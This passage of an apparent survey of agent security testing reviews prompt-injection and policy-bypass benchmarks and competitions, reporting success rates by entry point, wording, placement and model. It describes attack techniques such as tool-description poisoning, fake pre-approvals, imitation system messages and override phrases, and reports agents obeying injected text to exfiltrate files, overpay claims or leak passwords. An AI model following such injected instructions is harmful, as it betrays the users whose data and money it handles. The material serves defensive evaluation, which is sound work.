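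CAISI also thought AgentDojo's attack goals were too mild, so it added more serious ones. CAISI gave the agent a command line and added the goal of making it download and run a program from an untrusted address. Other new goals included sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three kinds of request.

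CAISI looked more closely at five goals, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom attack in which the agent sends away the user's five largest files, deletes the originals and demands money. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. Attempts to run a malicious script succeeded often, and they were serious because the script could give the attacker a foothold on the user's computer. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that they should still be taken seriously because the damage would be so great.

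The 57% average came from trying each attack once. When CAISI ran each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once, the average rose to 80%. The attacks must have differed greatly in their chance of working, because if every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. Even an attack that works only one time in ten has a 93% chance of working at least once in 25 tries, so the attacks that never worked probably had a very low chance each time. Repetition mattered most for attacks that would usually fail on a single try. How much weight to give the 80% figure depends on how many tries an attacker would get against the agent. Someone can easily send 25 emails to an inbox, but an attacker who has to break into a company's website to plant each payload may get only one try.

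The stronger attacks from the joint exercise are not public, according to Inspect Evals. This keeps them from criminals, but developers who download AgentDojo get the older attacks. An attack success rate of 8% on the public version could therefore understate the risk, as did the 11% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored before the institutes wrote attacks for it.

### Attacks that age

Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw this problem. They argued that anyone can build a defence that stops a specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Each attack is a small program that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. The wording mattered even in their own tests, where picking the best of four payloads for each pair raised the success rate against GPT-4o by about ten percentage points. The fault therefore lies less with the benchmark than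 with testers who run the standard payload and report the result as the agent's security.

Adding new attacks to AgentDojo doesn't make its four small simulated workplaces more realistic. *MetaPI* contrasts them with Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' ability to work at a command line, which had two major new versions in the summer of 2026. The MetaPI toolkit therefore borrows its tasks from such ability tests. It records an agent doing a task without interference, finds text that an outsider could have written, and chooses a harmful goal. A language model then writes a payload and revises it for up to 12 rounds.

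The researchers made 183 attacks this way from three ability tests. Against an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash without a defence, 50.0% of attacks in a personal assistant's apps succeeded, as did 45.9% in customer service and 44.4% at the command line. Attacks in the personal assistant tasks succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, but still more than 20% of the time against each. These rates count an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call never runs, so they are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's.

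### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In their survey of the field, Wang and colleagues raise a different problem, which better attacks alone would not fix. They argue that existing benchmarks give the agent requests that already settle what it should do. An agent that ignores all guidance in the text it reads could therefore still get full marks, and so could a defence that makes it do this. Real users often leave the decision to the agent, for example by asking it to follow the instructions in a project's setup file or do whatever a colleague asked for in an email. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a message telling the agent to enter a confirmation code. An agent that refuses all such instructions would resist the injection but could not complete tasks that depend on following them.

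Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, define them by writing the correct next action as

a = π(q, C)

where q is the user's request, C is everything relevant the agent has read so far, and π is the agent's rule for choosing an action. A task is context-dependent if the correct action depends on C. "Send $500 to this account" is not, because the request fixes the action. "Pay my latest electricity bill" is, because the amount and the account are on the bill. A context-aware attack adds a payload to the piece of C that the decision rests on, for example a note on the bill asking for a service charge to another account.

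Wang and colleagues overstate the criticism when they claim AgentDojo offers only direct tasks. Its bill-paying task is almost the same as Weng and colleagues' example, and in another, the agent has to find Dora's address on her website before it can invite her. A weaker version of the criticism holds. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that in many of AgentDojo's pairs, the user's task only requires reading, while the attacker's requires sending or changing something. A defence can stop those attacks by taking away the tools the attacker needs, without hindering the user's task. The tools needed for the user's task would also be enough for the attack in only 17% of the pairs.

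*AutoDojo* (2026), which adds an automated search for payloads to AgentDojo, sorts requests by how much they leave open. Of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks, it classifies 12 as leaving the action open, 30 as leaving a detail of the action open, and 18 as specifying everything.

### AgentPI

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark based on five ways an agent may have to rely on what it reads, with a matching attack for each.

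| What the agent must do | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool the user asked for | Action switching | The user wants a refund moved to savings; the payload orders a bill payment instead |
| Take a value from a record | Parameter manipulation | The agent is splitting a dinner bill; a false correction changes the total |
| Check a condition | Branch divergence | The user allows a transfer only if the balance exceeds $5,000; the balance is $100, but a transaction note contradicts it |
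| Work something out | Reasoning corruption | The agent must find the highest-paying client; the payload declares the data corrupt and names someone else |
| Follow instructions in a named place | Delegation exploitation | The agent looks up a cancellation code; the payload poses as a system error and proposes a transfer |

The benchmark has 200 samples, with ten of each attack in each of four settings. The settings are modelled on the same kinds of workplace as AgentDojo's, and the agent has 66 tools across them. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and measured how often attacks succeeded, how well the agent did its tasks when there was no attack, and how much time and text it used.

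Progent, the defence that stopped so many legitimate tasks, and MELON both check the agent's tool calls. They cut delegation exploitation and action switching to almost nothing, but neither did much better than having no defence when tested on the other three attacks. This is because if the user asked for a transfer, the transfer tool has to be available, and checking whether the agent may use it won't reveal that the amount is wrong or that the condition for the transfer was never met. Defences that only reword or mark the text left utility roughly unchanged but gave little protection. An agent using Task Shield, which has a second model compare each action with the user's request, took about three times as long as an undefended one.

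The results show persuasively where such checks fail, but they do not reliably show how often current agents would fall for these attacks. Wang and colleagues ran every test on GPT-4o-mini, with 40 samples per attack, so one sample changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Other researchers could not repeat the test because AgentPI was never released, according to Weng and colleagues, who built a larger benchmark called AgentLure. It has 320 samples, with payloads in six entry points, including stored memory and messages from other agents. Without a defence, attacks on it succeeded 28.8% of the time.

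Context-dependent tasks also make it harder to say what counts as prompt injection. The false correction to the dinner bill puts a wrong number where the agent was supposed to look for a number, but it doesn't instruct the agent to do anything. Wang and colleagues accept this and argue that the definition of prompt injection should expand to cover untrusted data that an agent wrongly treats as trusted. Under a definition that broad, though, a benchmark would penalise an agent for believing any lie, including some that a careful human assistant would also believe.

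*MetaPI*, which shares four authors with the AgentPI study, defines prompt injection more narrowly, based on who wrote the text. If the user's task relies on someone's text, an attack counts only if it causes something that person has no right to claim or decide. A job applicant's false claims about their own qualifications therefore don't count, but an instruction to hire them does. An electricity company that inflates its own bill has overcharged the customer, which is a matter for a fraud check. If a stranger's email gets the agent to pay the same inflated amount, that is prompt injection. AgentPI's balance attack counts because the writer of the transaction note has no authority over the account balance. Whether the dinner bill attack counts depends on whether the correction came from the restaurant.

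## Prompt robustness: the same attack in a different place or wording

A benchmark score usually comes from testing one wording of a payload in one kind of place. Prompt robustness testing checks whether the score still holds when the tester changes the payload's wording, position or context but keeps the attacker's goal. It often doesn't, and the differences are large enough to change which of two models a developer would choose.

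### One payload, two entry points

Sakib and colleagues ran AgentDojo's tasks on 13 models, with one tool under the attacker's control. They disguised their payload as a workplace policy, with a warning that the tool would produce corrupted output unless the agent first carried out the attacker's goal. In one condition they added the payload to the text the tool returned, and in the other to the tool's description, which the model reads before it decides which tools to call. Everything else stayed the same, including the payload's wording and the programs that checked for success.

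Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when placed in the tool's output and 74.6% when placed in its description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two placements. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking based on tool outputs was almost useless for predicting the ranking based on descriptions.

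To measure how much a test of tool outputs alone can miss, the researchers define a model's worst-entry-point risk in each workplace:

worst-entry-point risk = the larger of (attack success rate through tool output, attack success rate through tool description)

These are the figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Workplace | Through tool output | Through description | Worst-entry-point risk |
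|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.3% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Slack | 81.9% | 67.6% | 81.9% |
| Travel | 47.6% | 35.7% | 47.6% |
| Workspace | 2.7% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Average | 45.4% | 44.6% | 51.2% |

Testing tool outputs alone underestimates this model's risk by 5.8 percentage points, even though the choice of entry point appears to make no difference to the model when only the averages for the two entry points are compared.

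Across all 13 models, the mean underestimate was 9.1 points but the median was 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for about four fifths of the total. Some of the small underestimates are probably noise, because the larger of two imprecise rates tends to be too high. DeepSeek-V3's underestimate of 0.7 points, for example, comes from 10 successes instead of 8 in a single workplace.

The median understates the importance of the two exceptions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool outputs, but attacks through descriptions succeeded 29.4% of the time on average. These two models were the only ones with attack success rates below 10% on tool outputs. A developer who tested only tool outputs and set a 10% limit would therefore have approved only the two models with the largest weaknesses that the test missed.

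How much a weakness to attacks in tool descriptions matters depends on who can write the descriptions. Anyone can send an agent's user an email, but an attacker has to publish a tool or tamper with one to change its description. An operator that writes all its own tools can reasonably worry less. For operators that install other people's tools, a poisoned tool can do harm without running. In 50 of the 98 test cases in *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), one tool's description is written to make the model call a different, legitimate tool with details the attacker has chosen, so a tester who monitored only the poisoned tool would miss the attack.

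### Predicting the riskier entry point

Sakib and colleagues also tested whether the riskier entry point could be predicted. For each model, they found which entry point had the higher average success rate in three of the four workplaces and predicted that the same one would be riskier in the fourth. They repeated this with each workplace left out in turn, and 76.9% of the 52 predictions were correct. Attacks at the predicted entry point succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 46.5% if every prediction had been correct.

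This is only modest evidence that the weakness carries over. A tester who always chose tool outputs would have been right in 31 of the 52 cases, with three ties. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in success rate runs from −1.5 to 18.2 percentage points, so there may have been no gain. Llama 3.3 70B had been vulnerable mainly to payloads in tool outputs, but in a small follow-up outside AgentDojo, 25% of those payloads succeeded, compared with 75% of payloads in descriptions.

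A short trial seems a better guide. When the researchers tried five pairs of tasks at both entry points and used the more vulnerable one for the remaining pairs, attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time. This method works as well as predicting from other workplaces, and it requires no earlier results.

### Defences that cover one entry point

The entry point also affects how effective a defence appears. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking workplace.

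| Defence | Attacks through tool output | Attacks through description | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Put delimiters around tool output | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filter the list of tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request and adding delimiters both act on the text that accumulates while the agent is running. A tool's description reaches the model separately, in the list of available tools, so the delimiters never enclose it. The filter acts on that list and can remove a poisoned tool, but it also removed tools that the agent needed. The delimiters barely helped even with tool outputs, so of the two prompt-level defences, only repeating the request had a clear benefit anywhere.

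### README files, code files and web pages

Tool outputs are themselves a mixed category. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, compared 36 entry points in coding, in AgentDojo's simulated tools, and in workplace apps such as Slack and GitHub. They built 30 long tasks that lead an agent through several of these places and combined them with 24 attack goals. The payload's wording stayed fixed, and they put it at the start, middle or end of each text. They counted only the runs in which the agent had read the payload:

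conditional attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks whose payload the agent read

An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed payloads in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as the same payloads in code or data files. The researchers call this the trust region effect, although they measured only what agents did, not anything like trust inside the model. Two of the seven coding goals, listing every file for later collection and adding a vulnerable database query, produced most of the difference. The file-listing attack succeeded 86% of the time from a README and 19% from a code file. But a request to write a discriminatory selection function worked 10% of the time from a code file and never from a README, so there may be no single riskiest place for a payload, even for one model.

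Payloads at the end of a text succeeded most often in all three settings, but the advantage was clear only with AgentDojo's tools, where GPT-4o followed 51.2% of payloads at the end and 39.5% of those at the start. In coding, the rates for GPT-5.4 were 13.0% at the end and 12.6% at the start. *LongPIBench* (2026) found a bigger effect in code review, where moving the payload from the start of a long input to the end raised the success rate from 53% to 87%.

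Leaving out payloads the agent never read is right for comparing places, but the resulting rate isn't the chance that an attack will work. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs. If an agent follows 80% of the payloads it reads in such files but opens the files in 5% of its tasks, the attacker succeeds in 4% of tasks. A test report should give both the success rate among payloads the agent read and the rate across all tasks.

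Guo and colleagues separated the effect of placement from that of content in attacks on GPT-4o. They ranked places by how often a standard payload had worked there on a training set, and trained a small model to write better payloads.

| Payload | Place | Success on new attack goals | Success on new user tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Standard | Highest-ranked available | 34.7% | 77.1% |
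| Learned | Highest-ranked available | 62.7% | 81.8% |

With new user tasks, the better place added 38.3 points and the better payload only 4.7. With new goals, the better place added 9.1 points and the better payload 28.0, so neither is always more important. The comparison doesn't include the learned payload in a random place, so it is unclear whether a strong payload depends on a good place.

The most effective place for an attack is also hard to guess. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose one for attacks on AgentDojo's tools, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the fixed ranking. Testers should measure several places instead of picking the one that looks most dangerous.

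The fixed payload rarely worked on some current models. Across the three settings, its conditional success rate was at most 0.6% on GPT-5.6 and 2.6% on Claude Opus 5, but it reached 67.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding. When rates are near zero, testers cannot tell whether placement matters without a stronger payload.

### Wording, format and language

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested wording and format together, using documents meant to make an assistant save a false memory. It tried each combination of five wordings and four formats on 30 samples per model. Success rates varied little with format but greatly with wording. On GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save the information worked 97.5% of the time, while a minimal note worked 2.5% of the time.

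*GitInject* (2026) tested a coding agent on GitHub with two payloads, using ten model-written paraphrases of each. All of them worked in the project's configuration file, which gives the agent its instructions, and all of them failed in the text of a proposed change. This seems to contradict the finding in *Hidden in Memory* that wording matters, but the paraphrases may have been too similar to show an effect. They varied the phrasing, the order of sections and the surrounding text, while *Hidden in Memory* varied how directly the text made its request.

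Forceful language can weaken an attack. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) added a marker of importance, an order to ignore previous instructions, or both to a payload and kept everything else identical. The order to ignore previous instructions reduced the attack's effect on average, though in most cases it changed little. Sakib and colleagues saw something similar when they removed parts of their payload and tested it on models vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions. Removing the claim to override earlier instructions raised the success rate from 42.2% to 58.3%, but the attacker's instruction alone succeeded only 21.7% of the time. Testing with only the most aggressive payload may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

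There is less evidence on whether changing an attack's language helps it succeed. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated search for payloads, hijacked an agent in one of AgentDojo's travel scenarios by writing the whole instruction in French, after a fixed set of payloads had failed there. This single success is a reason for testers to try other languages, but it does not show how often switching languages would help an attacker.

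### Attacks that resemble the user's task

All these variants keep the attacker's goal the same. An agent may resist them because that goal is unrelated to its task, yet still accept a small change to the task itself. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this second kind of attack near-target prompt injection. In its example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An ordinary test payload might contain an instruction to print an unrelated word, whereas a near-target payload contains an instruction to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m.

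The benchmark NTBench starts from a correct answer or action. A language model proposes outcomes that keep most of it but are wrong or harmful, and writes an instruction meant to cause each one. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, and the harmful outcome is a payment of 51. Human annotators checked 600 of the proposed outcomes and confirmed between 87% and 98% of them, depending on the type.

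Gong and colleagues tested each model with three fixed attacks of each type per sample, and counted the sample as a successful attack if any of the three worked. They excluded errors that the model also made without an attack. For comparison, they used three attacks whose goals had not been fitted to the task. These are some of the results on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions from a document.

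| Model | Ordinary goals | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |

The results for Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, suggest that it learned, at least in part, to reject off-topic requests. For all seven models, one near-target attack with an incorrect goal worked more often than three ordinary attacks, so extra attempts don't explain the extra successes.

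The gap was also large on AgentDojo, where the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 2.3% to 32.4% with incorrect goals. That comparison is less fair, because a near-target attack aimed at a tool call succeeded once the agent made the call, while an ordinary attack had to pass AgentDojo's own check. The 32.4% also includes errors as mild as scheduling a payment a day late. With harmful goals, the rate was 5.7%. A developer should test both incorrect and harmful goals and report them separately, because an agent that often makes small errors on a stranger's instructions is unreliable even if few of them are harmful.

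### Long tasks, run with and without an attack

The length of the task and the program around the model can also change the result. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing bugs or deploying software. The agent worked in an isolated environment and issued one command per turn. The researchers ran the tasks first without an attack and then with whichever of 56 attacks suited each task, for a total of 720 clean runs and 26,220 attacked runs without a defence.

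INFUSE counts an attack as successful only if the payload influences what the agent does or decides. Noticing the payload, quoting it or reasoning about it is not enough. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a planted request to enable remote access, described it as a social engineering attempt and went on writing the documentation it had been asked for. A check that searched the agent's output for words from the payload could have counted this as a successful attack.

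A language model applied the rule to each run, and a program separately checked for traces such as stolen files or altered credentials. On average, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time by the model's labels and 15.4% by the program's. Across all runs, including those with defences, the labels differed in about 11%. In roughly three quarters of these cases, only the model marked the run as compromised, most often because the agent had started to follow the payload but had not finished. In the rest, only the program did, usually because the agent had done something innocent that matched the program's pattern.

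In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied, so its verdict on any one run is unreliable. The average of 19.6% is still probably about right. A panel of three models agreed with the human labels much better, and on a larger set of runs it found slightly fewer compromises than the single judge, 17.6% against 19.5%.

Average utility fell from 63.2% in clean runs to 51.3% under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.4%, but its utility fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs but still completed 94.3% of the tasks, so its users would often have had little reason to suspect an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

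Longer tasks don't seem inherently more dangerous. In INFUSE, models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to be easier to attack, but a given model's longer runs were no more likely to end in compromise than its shorter ones. Guo and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in short coding tasks (23.8%) than in long ones (10.7%).

The program that runs the agent may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks with the same models in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, and only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too. Even so, a developer should test the complete product, not just the model.

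### Planning the variants

A systematic test starts from one baseline attack. The tester then changes one feature at a time:

- Wording: *DefenseComposer* (2026) frames a single goal in six ways, namely as a plain request, an order to ignore earlier instructions, an imitation system message, an emphatic command, a message from the user that must come first, and a ready-made tool call. Paraphrases should keep the same names, amounts and other details, or the goal changes along with the wording.
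- Language: the tester translates the payload and leaves the user's request alone, then translates the surrounding document too, since a foreign sentence in an English email may stand out.
- Format: the same words appear as a paragraph, a code comment, a table cell or an error message.
- Position: the payload moves between the start, middle and end of a text, and between entry points. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) also varies which tool call in the sequence returns it.

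Six wordings, three languages, four formats and three positions make 216 combinations. Changing one feature at a time from the baseline requires 13, but it misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a wording that works in a README and nowhere else. A fractional factorial design is a compromise that tests the effect of each feature and of a few chosen combinations. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used one to study harmless instructions, where testing every combination would have required 120.

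Each variant needs several runs, a matching run without an attack, and a check that the agent read the payload. The tester should report the worst variant as well as the average, because an attacker can choose the worst one.

An attack that works in every variant doesn't depend on a particular phrase, so a filter that looks for phrases is unlikely to stop it. The tester learns much less when every variant fails. Ten failures out of ten, as in *GitInject*, are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The variants may also share a weakness that a better payload would avoid. In Guo and colleagues' final test, three standard payloads failed every time against GPT-5.4, but a payload from their trained attacker succeeded 33.3% of the time by imitating the start of a new user message.

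Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can revise the payload after each failure. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original payloads succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. With up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 65.23% and 30.66%, reversing which model appeared safer.

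## Policy bypass: the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

Policy bypass testing starts from the operator's rules and checks whether an attacker can get the agent to break one, whereas a robustness test starts from an attack and varies it. A deployment policy is a rule the operator sets for a particular agent, such as a spending limit, an age check or a ban on disclosing other people's records. Such rules go beyond a model's general safety training. For example, selling insulin is harmless in itself, but a pharmacy may forbid its agent from charging more than $35 a vial.

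### From a rule to a check

An operator can write a policy as a sentence in the system prompt, but a tester has to turn that sentence into an event that a program can recognise. Suppose a company has an agent that reviews expense claims and can pay them.

1. **The rule.** The system prompt tells the agent to pay claims of up to $500 and send larger ones to a manager.
2. **The false claim of authority.** An employee claims $4,800 and writes in the justification field that a vice-president has already approved it, citing a memo and an approval code. Neither exists.
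3. **The forbidden call.** The agent calls the payment tool for the full amount.
4. **The check.** After the run, a program compares the log of tool calls with the company's records. The attack succeeded if the agent paid more than $500 on a claim that no manager had approved.

The program should add up all the payments on a claim, or an attacker could get past the check by having the agent pay $480 ten times. To measure benign utility, the tester also needs honest claims, including some just under the limit and some large ones with a real approval.

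The company could enforce the same rule in the payment tool's code:

pay the claim only if (total paid on the claim + this payment ≤ $500) or (a manager's approval is on record)

The tool would read the total and the approval from records that the employee can't edit. The model might still accept the memo's claims, but the payment would fail. Some policies are harder to put into code. A program can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't reliably determine whether a dinner was a business expense, so that rule still depends on the model.

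### The challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long public competition to break such policies, the largest of its kind at the time. Gray Swan, a firm that sells security testing for AI, ran it in March and April 2025 with funding from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 anonymised models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Over 60,000 of the about 1.8 million attacks broke a policy.

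The scenarios covered four classes of violation. Participants typed direct attacks into the chat and placed indirect ones in part of a tool's output, such as the description of one event in a list a calendar agent had retrieved.

| Class | Example of a violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | A medical agent discloses another patient's records | 7.8% | 29.8% |
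| Conflicting objectives | A pharmacy's agent knowingly overcharges for insulin | 7.0% | – |
| Prohibited content | A hiring agent gives an underqualified applicant a high score | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | A calendar agent deletes all of a user's events for the year | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and more often in every class that had both. The two kinds were tested in different scenarios, so the indirect attacks may have had easier goals, which would explain part of the gap. Many of the direct attacks are closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection in Willison's sense, because the attacker is the user. The indirect column is more relevant to a developer worried about emails from strangers.

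Programs judged violations that left a clear trace. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to overwrite another user's data, and a program checked whether the user ID in the tool call differed from the current user's. When a rule concerned content, such as a ban on speaking a certain language, three language models voted on whether the agent had broken it. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute.

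Some participants fooled the judges as well as the agents. One got an agent to repeat "week-end" 100 times, which the judges accepted as French, a forbidden language. Another convinced the pharmacy's agent that its insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, so the agent accepted $350 a vial as a fair price. Zou and colleagues call the insulin sale a false positive because the scenario required the agent to break the rule knowingly. That makes sense for a study of whether agents adopt harmful goals, but an operator would want to count the sale as a violation whatever the agent believed. The expense check above would count a violation even if the memo had fooled the agent.

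### Why the benchmark gives near-100% rates

Zou and colleagues used the winning attacks to build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They removed doubtful wins with a stricter judging model, then sampled up to five of the remaining attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840. They tested these on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Models broke the policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most broke it in close to 100% with ten.

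These rates are much higher than the success rate of ordinary attempts in the competition. The model-by-model results that Gray Swan (2025) published add up to 62,137 successes in about 1.8 million chats, or 3.5%. (The percentages in the table above are higher, perhaps because Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions instead of chats.) The benchmark leaves out the 96.5% of attempts that failed. It also counts a scenario as broken if any one of the attacks on it works. If each try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

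1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try (p) | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 30% | 97% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, even ordinary attempts would break 97% of scenarios within 100 tries. Ten are enough because the attacks were chosen from those that had already worked. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally effective, so the formula only illustrates how the two effects combine.

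A score near 100% therefore means that, for almost every policy, the collection contains at least one attack that works. That matters if attackers can copy proven attacks from one another, but neither this score nor the 3.5% is the chance that a single attempt against a deployed agent will succeed. The 3.5% could overstate that chance because participants were competing for money and got immediate feedback, which most attackers would not have. It could also understate it because it includes the failed experiments of people who were still learning.

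### Size, capability and transfer

Zou and colleagues report minimal correlation between a model's robustness and its size or capability in their summary, but their analysis found that more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, with many exceptions. They describe GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks succeeded 2.58% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 2.41% against GPT-4o in Gray Swan's results. More reasoning didn't reliably lower the rate, which fell from 1.61% to 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was 4.23% for o3-mini at its ordinary setting and 4.75% at its high one. Claude models had the three lowest rates, so a developer's training methods may matter more than size.

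Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Some attacks also transferred between policies. One template, with a blank for the harmful request, led to policy violations in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Other common attacks imitated a new system prompt, the model's own reasoning or the start of a new session.

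The replay method may have made some attacks look more transferable than they were. The researchers kept the earlier turns of each conversation, including the original model's replies, and had the new model respond to the attacker's last message. An attack that had taken several turns to make the first model more compliant therefore didn't have to persuade the second from the start.

### Newer models on the benchmark

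Later models do better. The Decoder reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. As with CAISI's repeated attacks, the 63% is well below the rate expected if attempts were independent, about 99%, so Opus 4.5 probably resisted some attack goals much better than others.

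It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new attacks. In the system card for Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan had selected attacks with especially high transfer rates, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original 4,700 attacks. The developers that sponsored the competition also received all of its attack data, which could have helped them prepare their next models. Anthropic's report on the newer Mythos 5.1 cites a different external benchmark, for indirect injection, and scores on the two tests can't be compared.

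### AgentBeats: do bypasses depend on the domain?

If the same few techniques break policies in every kind of business, testers can focus on those techniques and worry less about covering each domain. The AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition that the cloud company Lambda ran with UC Berkeley in spring 2026, provides some evidence. Each of the 22 teams could submit an attacker and a defender. All of these agents were built on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, so that the teams competed on strategy. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* describes a check that failed any defender that refused ordinary requests.

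The final scoring used 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups by technique. Four techniques account for 664 of the attacks (46%) and worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One of them is fake pre-approval, used in the expense example, which also got an industrial supply agent to order 50 times too much. The other six groups were each concentrated in a single scenario. The title is therefore too strong. Techniques that work across domains are common, but a tester who used only those would miss many of the winning attacks.

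Two teams' results are consistent with this. One team's attacker identified the type of scenario and chose a specialised payload, and it fell at least 13 places when the scenarios changed. Another team's attacker, which used a general set of techniques, rose by at least as many. However, the grouping may not represent every success. *Adaptive Adversaries*, the later paper on the competition (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), counts 3,439 attacker wins in what appear to be the same battles.

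Jain and colleagues also tested larger models in these scenarios. In the expense scenario, the attacker writes the justification for a claim, and a program checks whether the agent's decision begins with the code for automatic approval. Attacks succeeded in 37 of 50 battles against gpt-oss-20b. They succeeded in none of 15 against Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of 15 each against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the attackers were also stronger models and had up to 15 tries per battle.

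Across all 21 scenarios, Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 7.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 16.8%. These averages obscure opposite weaknesses, which appeared again when the researchers ran more battles on the two policies below.

| Policy | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
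| A conference reviewer must not accept a paper whose scores are too low | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus 4.6 had a good average but was the worst of the three models at keeping the password secret. In one battle, Opus refused to share the password and then printed it while explaining how to encode special characters. Gemini's typical failure was to accept an author's claim that the reviewers had raised their scores.

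One defence also protected the paper policy but not the password policy. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt telling the agent to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Successful attacks on the paper policy fell from 13 of 45 to none, but attacks on the password policy succeeded in 18 of 45 battles with or without the paragraph. This is to be expected, since an attacker can ask for a password without contradicting anything. A developer who adds a defence should therefore retest every policy separately.

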